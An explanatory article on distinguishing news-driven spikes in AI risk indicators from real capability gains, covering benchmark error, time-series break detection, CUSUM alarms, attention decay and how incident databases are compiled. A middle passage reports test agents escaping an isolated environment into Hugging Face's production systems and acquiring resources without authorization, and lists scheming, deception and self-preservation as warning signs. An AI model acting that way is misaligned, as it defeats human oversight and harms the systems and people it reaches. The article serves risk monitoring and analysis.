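# Telling news-driven spikes in AI risk indicators apart from real changes in capability

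## What AI risk indicators measure and why they jump

An AI risk indicator is a number people track because they think it reflects the danger from artificial intelligence. Examples include incident counts, opinion polls, forecasts of when powerful systems will arrive, share prices and test scores. Regulators, insurers, journalists and AI companies watch these numbers because nobody can observe the danger itself. All of these numbers sometimes jump. Some jumps happen because AI systems have gained new abilities, while others come from luck, news coverage, heavier use or a change in how the indicator is measured. Analysts have to work out which of these caused a given jump.

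In an ordinary week, three AI risk indicators could all move without AI having become more capable or more dangerous. Suppose that on Monday an incident database shows 60 reports of harm involving chatbots for the past month, up from 30 the month before. On Wednesday, the median answer on a forecasting site for the arrival of human-level AI moves from 2033 to 2032. On Friday, a developer releases a model that solves 74% of the 500 tasks in a coding test, four points more than its predecessor. A lawsuit over one chatbot could have prompted reporters to look for similar cases, the forecasters could have read the resulting articles, and the new model could have had a lucky run or better software around it.

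### Four families of indicator

Whether a spike in an AI risk indicator reflects news or a real change in capability depends first on what the indicator records and how closely that is tied to capability. Capability here means what a model can do when properly tested, either alone or with a stated set of tools and budget.

Among AI risk indicators, evaluation scores measure capability most directly. An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and counts the successes, so the score depends on little besides the model's ability, the tasks, the scoring and the software.

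Incident reports are a much less direct measure of capability. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a crowdsourced collection that draws mainly on news articles, and the OECD's similar monitor include some entries in which nobody was harmed, such as reports of safety tests or potential dangers. An actual harm usually appears in them only after a company has deployed a system, someone has noticed the damage and a journalist has written about it. California provides a rare check on how much these databases miss, because it requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares AIID's monthly count of self-driving incidents with the state's count. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and shifting the series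 by up to six months did not produce a significant match. Part of the gap arises because the state counts minor collisions that few newspapers would cover. Even so, anyone following only the news-based count would have learned very little about how collisions rose and fell.

Opinions, the third family of indicators, depend on capability only through what people have seen or heard of it. Reported shifts in opinion also need careful reading. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) cites the World Economic Forum's finding that adverse outcomes of AI show the largest rise of any risk in its ranking, from thirtieth place to fifth. Both places come from the same edition of the ranking, thirtieth for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, so the rise does not show that anyone's opinion changed.

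Forecasts and market prices are the fourth family of indicators. Forecasters and investors have incentives to be accurate, and they respond to capability, but also to everything else that affects the future. Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, measured how strongly the shares of major US AI companies swing together, then isolated the shocks that hit only this industry. Those shocks coincided with product launches and new versions, but also with acquisitions and announcements about regulation, so a jump in this kind of price series can reflect a merger rather than a better model.

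### Five explanations of a jump

Chance produces variation even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. The invented model's four-point difference is within the widest of these ranges, though two runs picked at random are usually closer together than the best and worst of ten. Small counts also vary by chance. AIID records between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, so a doubling from one to two is almost no evidence of a real change.

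An attention effect is a change in an indicator that comes from more people looking, reporting or worrying. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an incident index for insurers, describes two opposing effects. AIID receives more reports when the public takes more interest in AI, but fewer per incident once AI becomes routine and mishaps no longer make news. The paper's guess is that the under-reporting is by far the larger effect. If so, a flat count could hide a growing harm. Attention can also generate more attention. In 2026 AIID published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran an article on the post, with a headline that attributed the finding to a "study".

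Exposure is how much people use AI, or how much effort they put into using it, during the period measured. If safety stays the same and twice as many people talk to chatbots, twice as many will be harmed.

A measurement change is a change in the tasks, scoring, software, definitions or data source behind an indicator. For example, in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add up the harm in AIID entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The database had begun to include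 estimates for whole populations alongside individual cases.

The remaining explanation is that capability has changed, so a model can now do something that earlier models could not do under the same conditions. Headline writers tend to choose this explanation first. Analysts usually reach it only after ruling out the other four, because much of the evidence for it comes from ruling them out.

### How reports can double while safety stays the same

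For reports of events, a simple identity ties exposure, harm and attention together:

reported events = exposure × harm rate per use × probability of a report

Suppose that in the first month of the invented case people hold 10 million chatbot conversations, one in 100,000 does harm, and 30% of harms reach the database. That makes 100 harms and 30 reports. In the second month people hold 12.5 million conversations and the harm rate is unchanged, but after the lawsuit 48% of harms reach the database. That makes 125 harms and 60 reports. Reports doubled with no change in the risk per conversation, because use rose by a factor of 1.25 and the probability that a harm is reported rose by a factor of 1.6 (1.25 × 1.6 = 2).

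An analyst cannot learn this from the count alone, because the count is one known number and the identity has three unknowns. The analyst needs outside figures for at least two of them. Mengesha and colleagues give an example using real but rather rough data. They estimated that US users held about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. Most of the fall comes from OpenAI's own figures for its newer models, which the estimate applies to every other company's chatbots. That is a large assumption, and the calculation gives only a 58.6% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

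Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. News-based databases over-represent large English-speaking companies, which *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its own data. They also favour acute, legally visible and alarming events, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes of incidents involving children. Slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event to report. A count can therefore jump because the mix of harms has shifted towards newsworthy ones.

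The identity has no separate term for capability. A more capable model may do more damage or make fewer mistakes per use, and it will probably attract more users. So a real gain in capability can raise or lower an incident count.

A jump can have more than one cause. A model release brings news coverage, new users, often new test software and sometimes new abilities, all within days. Several of these may have contributed to the 2026 spike in software vulnerabilities around Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Evidence of an attention effect shows that attention explains part of a jump, but not how much remains to be explained.

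### Benchmarks, standard errors and confidence intervals

Judging the role of chance in the invented week's coding test takes a little statistics. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a benchmark score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. People who worry about what a model can do in the world mostly care about generalized accuracy, and for estimating that, the coding test's 500 tasks are only a sample of the wider universe.

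A sample brings chance error, and the standard error is its typical size. For a simple average it equals the standard deviation of the results (how widely they spread) divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

SE = s / √n

When each task ends in success or failure and a share p succeeds, s is √(p(1 − p)). The older model solved 70% of 500 tasks, so s is about 0.46 and the standard error is 0.46/√500, or about 2 percentage points.

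A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, here from 66% to 74%. If someone drew many sets of 500 tasks from the same universe and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true generalized accuracy. The new model's 74% is at the edge of the old model's interval, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one, because the new score has a chance error too. A proper test uses the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Even on a benchmark with a few thousand items, a two-point gap is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for such comparisons.

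The calculation also assumes that chance affects each task separately, but some of it affects a whole run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared one score from each of two identical systems. Their test should have wrongly reported a difference in about 5% of such comparisons, but it did so in up to 26%.

### Capability, tools and risk

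Even if the four points hold up after all this, they may come from something other than the model. In a test, a model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, manages its context and sets its limits. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks with two harnesses, and it solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. The number of attempts also matters. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try and 52.9% when it had five tries and only one had to succeed. A claim about capability is therefore incomplete without the harness and the number of attempts allowed. A better harness can give users new abilities, and this may matter as much for risk as a better model would, but it is a mistake to credit the model with the gain.

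Risk depends on access and safeguards as well as capability. In July and August 2026, three sets of incidents came to light in which AI agents under test had acted against real systems without authorization. In the best known, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found the same three conditions behind all of them: the testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a path to the internet. With those classifiers on, real-time monitoring, and no path to the internet, the same models would be just as capable but pose less risk.

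Capability also played a part. OpenAI disclosed that the weakness in its test environment was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Since the weakness was the same but the outcome differed, the newer models' skill or persistence is the more likely cause, unless the testers also gave them more time or different instructions.

### Indicators and indications

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, analyses such cases using a distinction from military intelligence between indicators and indications. As Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues apply it to AI, an indicator is a sign that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that the sign has appeared. An indicator in this sense is a kind of behaviour, whereas a risk indicator such as an incident count is a number. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven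 indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong objective) and drift in a model's behaviour. They add a warning scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed. In August the institute placed the three sets of incidents at Level 2, mainly because they reached real systems and all involved unauthorized resource acquisition.

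Defining a warning sign in advance keeps people from choosing one after the fact. Someone who watches fifty data series for a jump will eventually find one, and can then find a reason why that series was the important one. Defining the sign in advance gives less protection against jumps caused by increased attention. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents were real, but they entered the record in July because that was when Anthropic looked for them. A warning level based on the number of known incidents can therefore rise simply because people search more.

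Each of the five explanations predicts something that the others do not, and this is what makes it possible to test them.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Compute the standard error of the change; repeat the measurement where possible | The change is small beside its standard error, or vanishes on a repeat |
| Attention effect | Compare the series with news coverage, and with a source that does not rely on news | The jump follows coverage and fades with it, while the other source stays flat |
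| Exposure | Divide the count by the amount of use or testing effort | The rate per use stays flat |
| Measurement change | Run an older model again under the new test conditions, or recount the old period under the new definitions | The old model's score, or the old period's count, jumps too |
| Capability | Compare old and new models on the same tasks with the same harness and budget, and set the new model against the earlier trend | The gain survives the other four checks and appears on several independent tests |

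## Telling a temporary spike from a lasting shift in a series

News coverage of an event tends to fade, while a model that has gained an ability normally keeps it. An analyst who sees a jump in an indicator can therefore wait to see whether it lasts. A real danger may grow in the meantime, so it helps to know how many months of data are needed to tell. Whether the jump lasts is also an imperfect test of a change in capability, because attention sometimes stays high permanently and real abilities sometimes drop out of the news.

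### The shapes a jump can take

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, treat the observed series as an ordinary series plus the effect of some outside event. Write ω for the size of the effect in the month when it first appears, and k for the number of months since then. A one-off outlier adds ω in that month and nothing afterwards, as when a clerk enters one batch of reports twice. A temporary change adds ω and then shrinks each month by a constant factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1:

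effect after k months = ωδ^k

A level shift adds ω in every month from then on. Chen and Liu point out that a temporary change becomes a one-off outlier when δ = 0 and a level shift when δ = 1. The closer δ is to 1, the longer a jump lasts. Chen and Liu recommend δ = 0.7 for finding temporary changes, which in monthly data means the effect halves in about two months.

They also define an innovational outlier, a shock that affects later values too because each value in the series depends on earlier ones. The effect fades if the series tends to return to its average, but it can be permanent if the series has no fixed average.

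Their list omits a change of slope, where the series begins to climb or fall by an extra ω every month. This shape belongs on a list for AI indicators because people often take up a new tool gradually. The table shows what each shape looks like in a series that held steady at 100 and then rose to 180.

| Shape | Effect k months after the jump | First four readings |
|---|---|---|
| One-off outlier | ω when k = 0, then nothing | 180, 100, 100, 100 |
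| Temporary change with δ = 0.6 | ωδ^k | 180, 148, 129, 117 |
| Level shift | ω | 180, 180, 180, 180 |
| Change of slope | ω(k + 1) | 180, 260, 340, 420 |

The first reading is the same in every row. Chen and Liu show that this problem is general. At the last observation in a series, the estimated effect is identical for all of their outlier types, so an analyst cannot identify the type from the data until another reading arrives.

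### How much one or two more months reveal

Suppose an incident database normally receives 100 reports a month, with random noise of standard deviation 20. After a widely covered accident, it receives 180. The analyst wants to know whether this is a temporary change with δ = 0.6 or a level shift, and for now assumes the size of the jump and δ are known.

One month later the two shapes predict 148 and 180. The difference is 32, or 32/20 = 1.6 standard deviations. Two months later they predict 129 and 180, a difference of about 51, or 2.6 standard deviations. If the noise in one month is independent of the noise in the next, the analyst can combine the two months by adding the squares and taking the root:

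√(1.6² + 2.56²) ≈ 3.0

An analyst who considers both shapes equally likely and picks whichever is closer to the data will be wrong about 21% of the time after one month, about 7% after two, and less than 2% after three.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the size of the jump is known. The reading of 180 includes noise, so the true jump could easily be 60 or 100. If the analyst has to estimate the jump from the same three readings, a decaying series lies only about 1.8 standard deviations from the best-fitting level shift. The speed of decay matters even more. With δ = 0.9, the next two readings would be about 172 and 165, and the analyst would need six more months, rather than two, to separate the shapes by three standard deviations.

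Chen and Liu tested their method on simulated series of 100 readings, each with a jump at the fortieth. In one set, each value depended partly on the previous one and the jump was four times the standard deviation of the noise, like the jump from 100 to 180. At a commonly used threshold, the method correctly identified both the date and the type of 93% of one-off outliers, 83% of temporary changes and only 62% of level shifts. These results used sixty readings after the jump. One likely reason level shifts did worst is that a lasting shift and strong dependence between neighbouring months are hard to tell apart when fitting a model.

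The threshold in such a search has to be higher than the two standard errors that are enough for a single comparison, because the method tests every date for every type of outlier and keeps the largest result. Chen and Liu suggest about 3.0 for series of 100 to 200 readings and 2.5 to 2.9 for shorter ones, and advise trying more than one value. In the simulations with a one-off outlier of four standard deviations, a threshold of 2.25 produced about four false outliers per series, while 3.0 produced about one per three series.

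### Interrupted time-series regression

An analyst who already knows the date of the event can skip the search. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the usual method, which epidemiologists use to judge vaccines and road-safety laws. It estimates the trend before the event, extends that trend past the event as a forecast of what would have happened anyway, and measures how the later data depart from it. With time counted so that the coefficients are easy to read, the equation is:

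Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the indicator, T is time and T₀ is the date of the event. X equals 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the jump in level at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Some versions multiply X by T instead of by (T − T₀). In those, β₂ measures the gap between the two trend lines at T = 0, which may be years before the event, rather than the jump at the event.

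In the incident example, a level shift would give a β₂ of about 80 and a β₃ of about 0. If the jump instead decayed with δ = 0.6 and the analyst had six readings from the event onwards, the best-fitting line would start about 67 above the old level and fall by 14 a month. If the flat baseline is treated as known, the standard error of that slope is about 4.8, so the decline would be clear. However, the line crosses the old level during the fifth month and keeps falling, while the real series flattens out. An analyst who expects a fading spike should therefore use δ^k in the regression instead of a straight line.

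Lopez Bernal and colleagues say analysts should choose the expected shape of the change before they look at the outcome, based on what they know about how the event should affect the series. An analyst who tries a level change, a slope change, a delayed change and a temporary change, and then reports the best fit, will often be fitting random variation.

Seasonality can create a false effect. If students use chatbots mainly during the school year, comparing summer months before a release with autumn months after it will show a rise unrelated to the release. Analysts can adjust for this by adding to their model a term for each calendar month, or pairs of sine and cosine curves that repeat every year.

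Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring readings to resemble each other, makes the data look more informative than they are. If one month's reports are high because a court case is running, next month's will probably be high too, so the two months are partly the same evidence. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between one month's noise and the next would cut the separation after two months from 3.0 standard deviations to about 2.6. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking whether the errors left over after the regression are still correlated and, if they are, using a model that allows for it. Another complication is that counts usually vary more than the simple Poisson model assumes.

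Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The basic model estimates that hospital admissions for acute coronary events then fell by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5% to 13.6%. Adjusting for seasonality and extra variation makes the interval almost twice as wide, from 4.7% to 16.1%. It still excludes zero because the series had 59 months with at least 600 admissions in each. Many AI incident series have only a handful of events a month.

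### Studies of AI releases

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI releases, with mixed success. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI-written text, in preprints on the medical server medRxiv. Its preregistered model used 24 quarters of data, with a break at the release of ChatGPT. The study found no upward jump at the release. Prevalence stayed around 4% for three quarters, doubled in 2024 and reached 23.5% of preprints in the third quarter of 2025. The slope coefficient was indistinguishable from zero before the release, at 0.010 per quarter, and increased by 0.199 afterwards (confidence interval 0.178 to 0.220). An analyst who looked only for a jump in early 2023 would have concluded that ChatGPT had no effect.

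Daily data can help when a release provokes a quick reaction. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used the method on a Reddit community of people with AI companions. It estimated separate changes in the level and slope of daily sentiment and topics around the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025.

The method can also find effects where none are plausible. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) examined 175 features of headline style around two releases, which required 350 regressions. At the usual 5% level, that many tests would produce about 17 significant results for each coefficient by chance. When the researchers tested earlier models as well, several features showed a significant sustained change after GPT-1, GPT-2 and Gopher, a DeepMind model that journalists could not have used to write headlines because, as far as the researchers knew, it never had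 a public web interface. The regressions used ordinary least squares, which ignores autocorrelation, and this may have produced more false positives.

It helps to run the same test on placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models how AI innovation and the public response to it move together, tested each month of 2022 for a break. Four months contained milestones such as the launches of Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The strongest break fell in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked eleventh out of twelve. Even a first-place ranking would have been weak evidence, since any given month has a one-in-twelve chance of ranking first by luck. A different measure in the same paper, the size of the shift in the coupling, peaked around ChatGPT's launch, but the paper treats the analysis of breaks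 as exploratory.

### Raising an alarm as the data arrive

Someone who monitors an indicator every month may not have an event date in mind, and needs a rule for deciding whether the latest readings show a change. A common choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up excesses over the baseline so that several moderately high months can raise an alarm together. For a possible rise in a series with normal noise, it works like this:

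1. Subtract the baseline from the new reading and divide by the standard deviation. A reading of 180 gives (180 − 100)/20 = 4.
2. Subtract an allowance, usually half the size of the shift worth detecting. To detect a shift of one standard deviation the allowance is 0.5, which leaves 3.5.
3. Add the result to the running total, and set the total to zero if it has become negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached the threshold, for example 5.

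If the running total starts at zero, the reading of 180 raises it to 3.5, which is too low to set off the alarm. If the next reading is 100, the total drops to 3.0 and keeps falling, so a one-off outlier of this size never sets off the alarm. A next reading of 148 would bring the total to 5.4, and one of 180 would bring it to 7.0. Either would set off the alarm that month. CUSUM can therefore show that a change has lasted more than a month, but the analyst still needs later readings to tell a fading spike from a lasting shift.

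*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version, which works for any kind of data. It replaces the first two steps with the log-likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the reading fits a changed series than an unchanged one. On average, this ratio is negative before a change and positive afterwards, so the total stays near zero until the change and then climbs.

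A low threshold catches changes early but produces more false alarms. The figures below come from a table of average waiting times for one-sided charts, published by the statistics company SAS. They are for an allowance of 0.5 and one reading a month.

| Threshold | Months between false alarms | Months to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Months to detect a shift of 4 standard deviations |
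|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 on a single series reduces false alarms from one a decade to one in about 78 years. It delays the alarm by less than a month when the jump is large, but by four months when a harm builds slowly. An institute that watches fifty independent indicators should expect a false alarm somewhere every two or three months with a threshold of 3, and about every year and a half with a threshold of 5. Positive autocorrelation makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

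Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the best achievable delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ |log α| / D

Here α is the false-alarm rate and D measures how different the readings are before and after the change. For normal noise, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. Halving the size of a shift therefore roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, whatever method the analyst uses. In their illustration, the readings shift by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500, which is far too small a change to see on a chart. CUSUM detected it 60 readings later. Halving the detection threshold would have made detection faster but also caused a false alarm at reading 112.

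Bayesian change-point detection gives the probability of a change instead of a yes-or-no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a list of possible run lengths (the time since the last change) and a probability for each. When a reading arrives, the algorithm calculates how well each run length would have predicted it. It then allows each run either to grow by one step or to end, with a chance of ending called the hazard, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it updates the estimated level for each run.

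Suppose the level changes about once in 50 months, a hazard of 2% per month, and the old level is known to be 100. The analyst expects a new level to be distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 50. A reading of 180 is then about 367 times more likely under a new level than under the old one, and it raises the probability that the level changed at that reading from 2% to about 88%. The result depends on these assumptions. If changes came about once in 500 months, the probability would be only about 42%.

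Adams and MacKay applied the algorithm to several kinds of data, including British coal-mine explosions from 1851 to 1962 that killed ten or more men. Like AI incident data, these are counts of rare, serious events. But the algorithm assumes that the level stays constant between changes, so a fading news spike doesn't fit it well. It may report one change when the spike begins and another when the spike has mostly faded.

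### How public attention fades

Choosing a sensible δ requires some idea of how attention behaves. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how a domestic problem in the United States suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time and then gradually fades from public attention, still largely unresolved. This issue-attention cycle has five stages: the problem exists but few people notice it, the public discovers it with alarm and is eager to solve it, people realize what progress would require, interest declines, and the issue settles into a quieter state.

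Downs's account has no decay rate, so it cannot be used to set δ, but it does suggest that a fall in public concern is poor evidence that a problem has gone away. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea against the activity of government organizations and found that this activity peaked when public concern was greatest or immediately afterwards. Offices and reporting schemes created at such a time can go on collecting cases long after public concern has fallen.

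Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, studied view counts for nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or varied at random. The other 10% had bursts of views that then declined in proportion to 1/t^p, where t is the time since the peak and a larger p means a faster decline.

Their model has two parts. People respond to something they have heard about after a delay, which is usually short but occasionally very long, and the probability of a delay of length t is proportional to 1/t^(1+θ). Each viewer may also lead others to watch. What happens after a peak depends on whether the burst came from an outside shock or built up by word of mouth, and on how many new viewers each viewer brings in:

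| Type of burst | Predicted exponent | Most common value of p | Share of day-1 views left on day 10 | Share left on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, little sharing | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 4% | 1% |
| Outside shock, much sharing | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 25% | 13% |
| Word of mouth, much sharing | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 63% | 51% |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. A single value of θ, 0.4 ± 0.1, accounts for all three exponents. The model also predicts that attention spread by word of mouth will grow before its peak, while an outside shock will arrive without warning. The YouTube data showed this difference. Crane and Sornette illustrate it with internet searches. Searches for "tsunami" shot up after the December 2004 disaster and then slowly declined, while searches for a Harry Potter film rose before its release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards.

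An analyst can use the build-up in a similar way. A sudden burst of interest in an AI danger suggests an outside event, such as a model release or a lawsuit, while a gradual build-up suggests that people are telling each other about it. Neither pattern shows whether the danger is real, and searches for the tsunami faded even though it was real.

The YouTube exponents from 2008 may not apply to AI news. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* reports one experiment where downloads of research papers declined with an exponent of 0.58, close to the YouTube value, and another where the exponent was near 1. *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure* (2009) proposes a faster decline, with an exponent of 2.5, for bursts driven by heavy media coverage, and looks for it among the 124 videos in the YouTube data with more than 50,000 views in a single day.

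The form of the decline matters for the incident example even if the exact exponent is uncertain. A temporary change loses the same fraction every month, while a 1/t^p decline starts quickly and then slows. If the extra 80 reports declined with p = 0.6, counting the month of the jump as month one, the readings would be 180, 153, 141, 135, 130 and 127. With a temporary change and δ = 0.6, the sixth reading would be 106. To anyone who expects a constant rate of decay, the slower series seems to have settled at a new level near 130, although attention alone could have produced these readings.

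### What persistence and decay can prove

Suppose that after a year the analyst is confident that the count has moved permanently from 100 to 180. A capability change could explain the shift, but so could a lasting change in attention, exposure or measurement. For example, a newspaper may have appointed a permanent AI reporter, or a regulator may have made reporting compulsory.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention that Italy had been gradually introducing a new blood test for coronary events since 2000. A test that detects cases doctors used to miss can permanently raise the number of recorded events, even if people's hearts are no worse. AI developers can likewise permanently raise the number of recorded incidents by improving their monitoring.

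A decline in the count is not conclusive either. The count can fall because mishaps no longer make news, because users learn to avoid a dangerous product, or because a company blocks the dangerous use, which lowers the risk without removing the ability from the model. An important change may also produce no jump when it first becomes possible, as the em-dash data show, because people need time to adopt the tool.

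Whether a jump fades or lasts gives some evidence of its cause. Suppose an analyst judges from past cases that 80% of jumps caused by attention fade within six months, compared with 40% of jumps caused by a gain in capability. If these are the only possible causes and seemed equally likely at first, a fade raises the probability of attention from 50% to 67%, while persistence raises the probability of a capability gain from 50% to 75%. These updates are useful but leave plenty of room for error, and the 80% and 40% figures are hard to estimate for a series with only a few past jumps.

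Changes that affect one group and not another provide stronger evidence. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend comparing places where the event happened at different times, or checking what happens after someone reverses it. If a developer releases a model in one country three months before another, and harm rises in each country just after its own release, worldwide news coverage is an unlikely cause. If the developer later withdraws the model and harm falls while coverage remains heavy, coverage is an even less likely cause. Both patterns could come from greater use of AI rather than new abilities, so the analyst also needs the rate of harm per use.

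They also suggest using a control series that the event should not have affected. For a suspected attention effect, this could be a count of the same harm that does not rely on news coverage, such as California's collision reports.

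## Correcting incident counts for news coverage

Few AI harms have an equivalent of California's collision reports, so analysts mostly depend on incident databases built from news. AIID and the OECD's monitor are two of the best known. News coverage affects their counts at several points, and an analyst needs to know where before choosing a correction.

### How the OECD monitor turns articles into incidents

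The OECD, which runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries involved no actual harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that has run in this form since November 2024.

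| Step | What happens | Where attention enters |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Event Registry, a news data service, processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups that involve AI, about 1,000 a day | Journalists must have covered the event and mentioned AI |
| Sorting | One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated | More AI news gives the models more chances to accept something by mistake |
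| Checking | The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label | The way most outlets present the event decides what it counts as |
| Description | A model writes the title, severity and other details from three articles, giving preference to high-ranking outlets | Prominent outlets' accounts shape the recorded severity |
| Merging | The system finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them | Articles published more than four days after the event are likely to become a separate entry |

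Late articles are a particular problem during a news spike. A lawsuit, verdict or official inquiry can prompt new coverage months later, so one death may produce several entries.

The OECD fairly describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as a "media discourse monitor". A warning is enough for something to be listed as a hazard. In November 2026, the monitor's front page listed a prediction by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. It also listed Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres. The monitor includes articles about trends as well. The OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry about a whole year's growth in deepfakes, and a simple count gives it the same weight as one car crash.

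The models also wrongly accept more events when there is more AI news. Suppose they accept two irrelevant events a day, alongside eight real incidents and hazards. If AI news triples while the number of real events stays the same, they will accept about six irrelevant events a day, and the daily total will rise from ten to about fourteen.

### How submissions and editors build the AI Incident Database

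AIID relies on contributors who read articles about AI failures and submit them. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions for 1,460 incidents. Just 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions, so a few people's reading habits can move the count. Most find articles during ordinary reading, although some use keyword alerts and searches. Attention therefore affects the count when a journalist picks a story, when a contributor notices it, and when an editor decides where to look for more.

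Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in AIID reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents. Growth rates measured from 2022 are therefore probably too high.

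The number of incidents added in a given month is an even less reliable measure of how many occurred that month. Atherton (2026) describes a batch of 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026, one of which dated from 2020. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 in the next three months, including older cases the editor found by searching Balkan news. A change in the number of additions may therefore reflect how much time editors had and which languages they searched.

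AIID also lists the reports attached to each incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) advises against using the number of reports to measure media attention, because it depends on how much effort submitters made as well as on how many articles existed. An analyst who wants to measure attention needs a separate source, such as the total volume of AI news.

### Dividing by AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes. Press summaries of the study give an average of 92 entries a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025. A trade article, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, gives a similar figure of about 330 for 2025. Over the same period, incidents and hazards stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all AI news. According to the monitor's front page, the share has gone down.

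Monthly entries rose from 92 in 2022 to 324, a factor of about 3.5. At 1,000 AI news events a day, or roughly 30,000 a month, the 324 entries are about 1.1% of AI news. If the share was also 1.1% in 2022, the 92 entries came from about 8,500 events a month. In that case, AI news also grew by a factor of about 3.5, and the corrected count did not grow.

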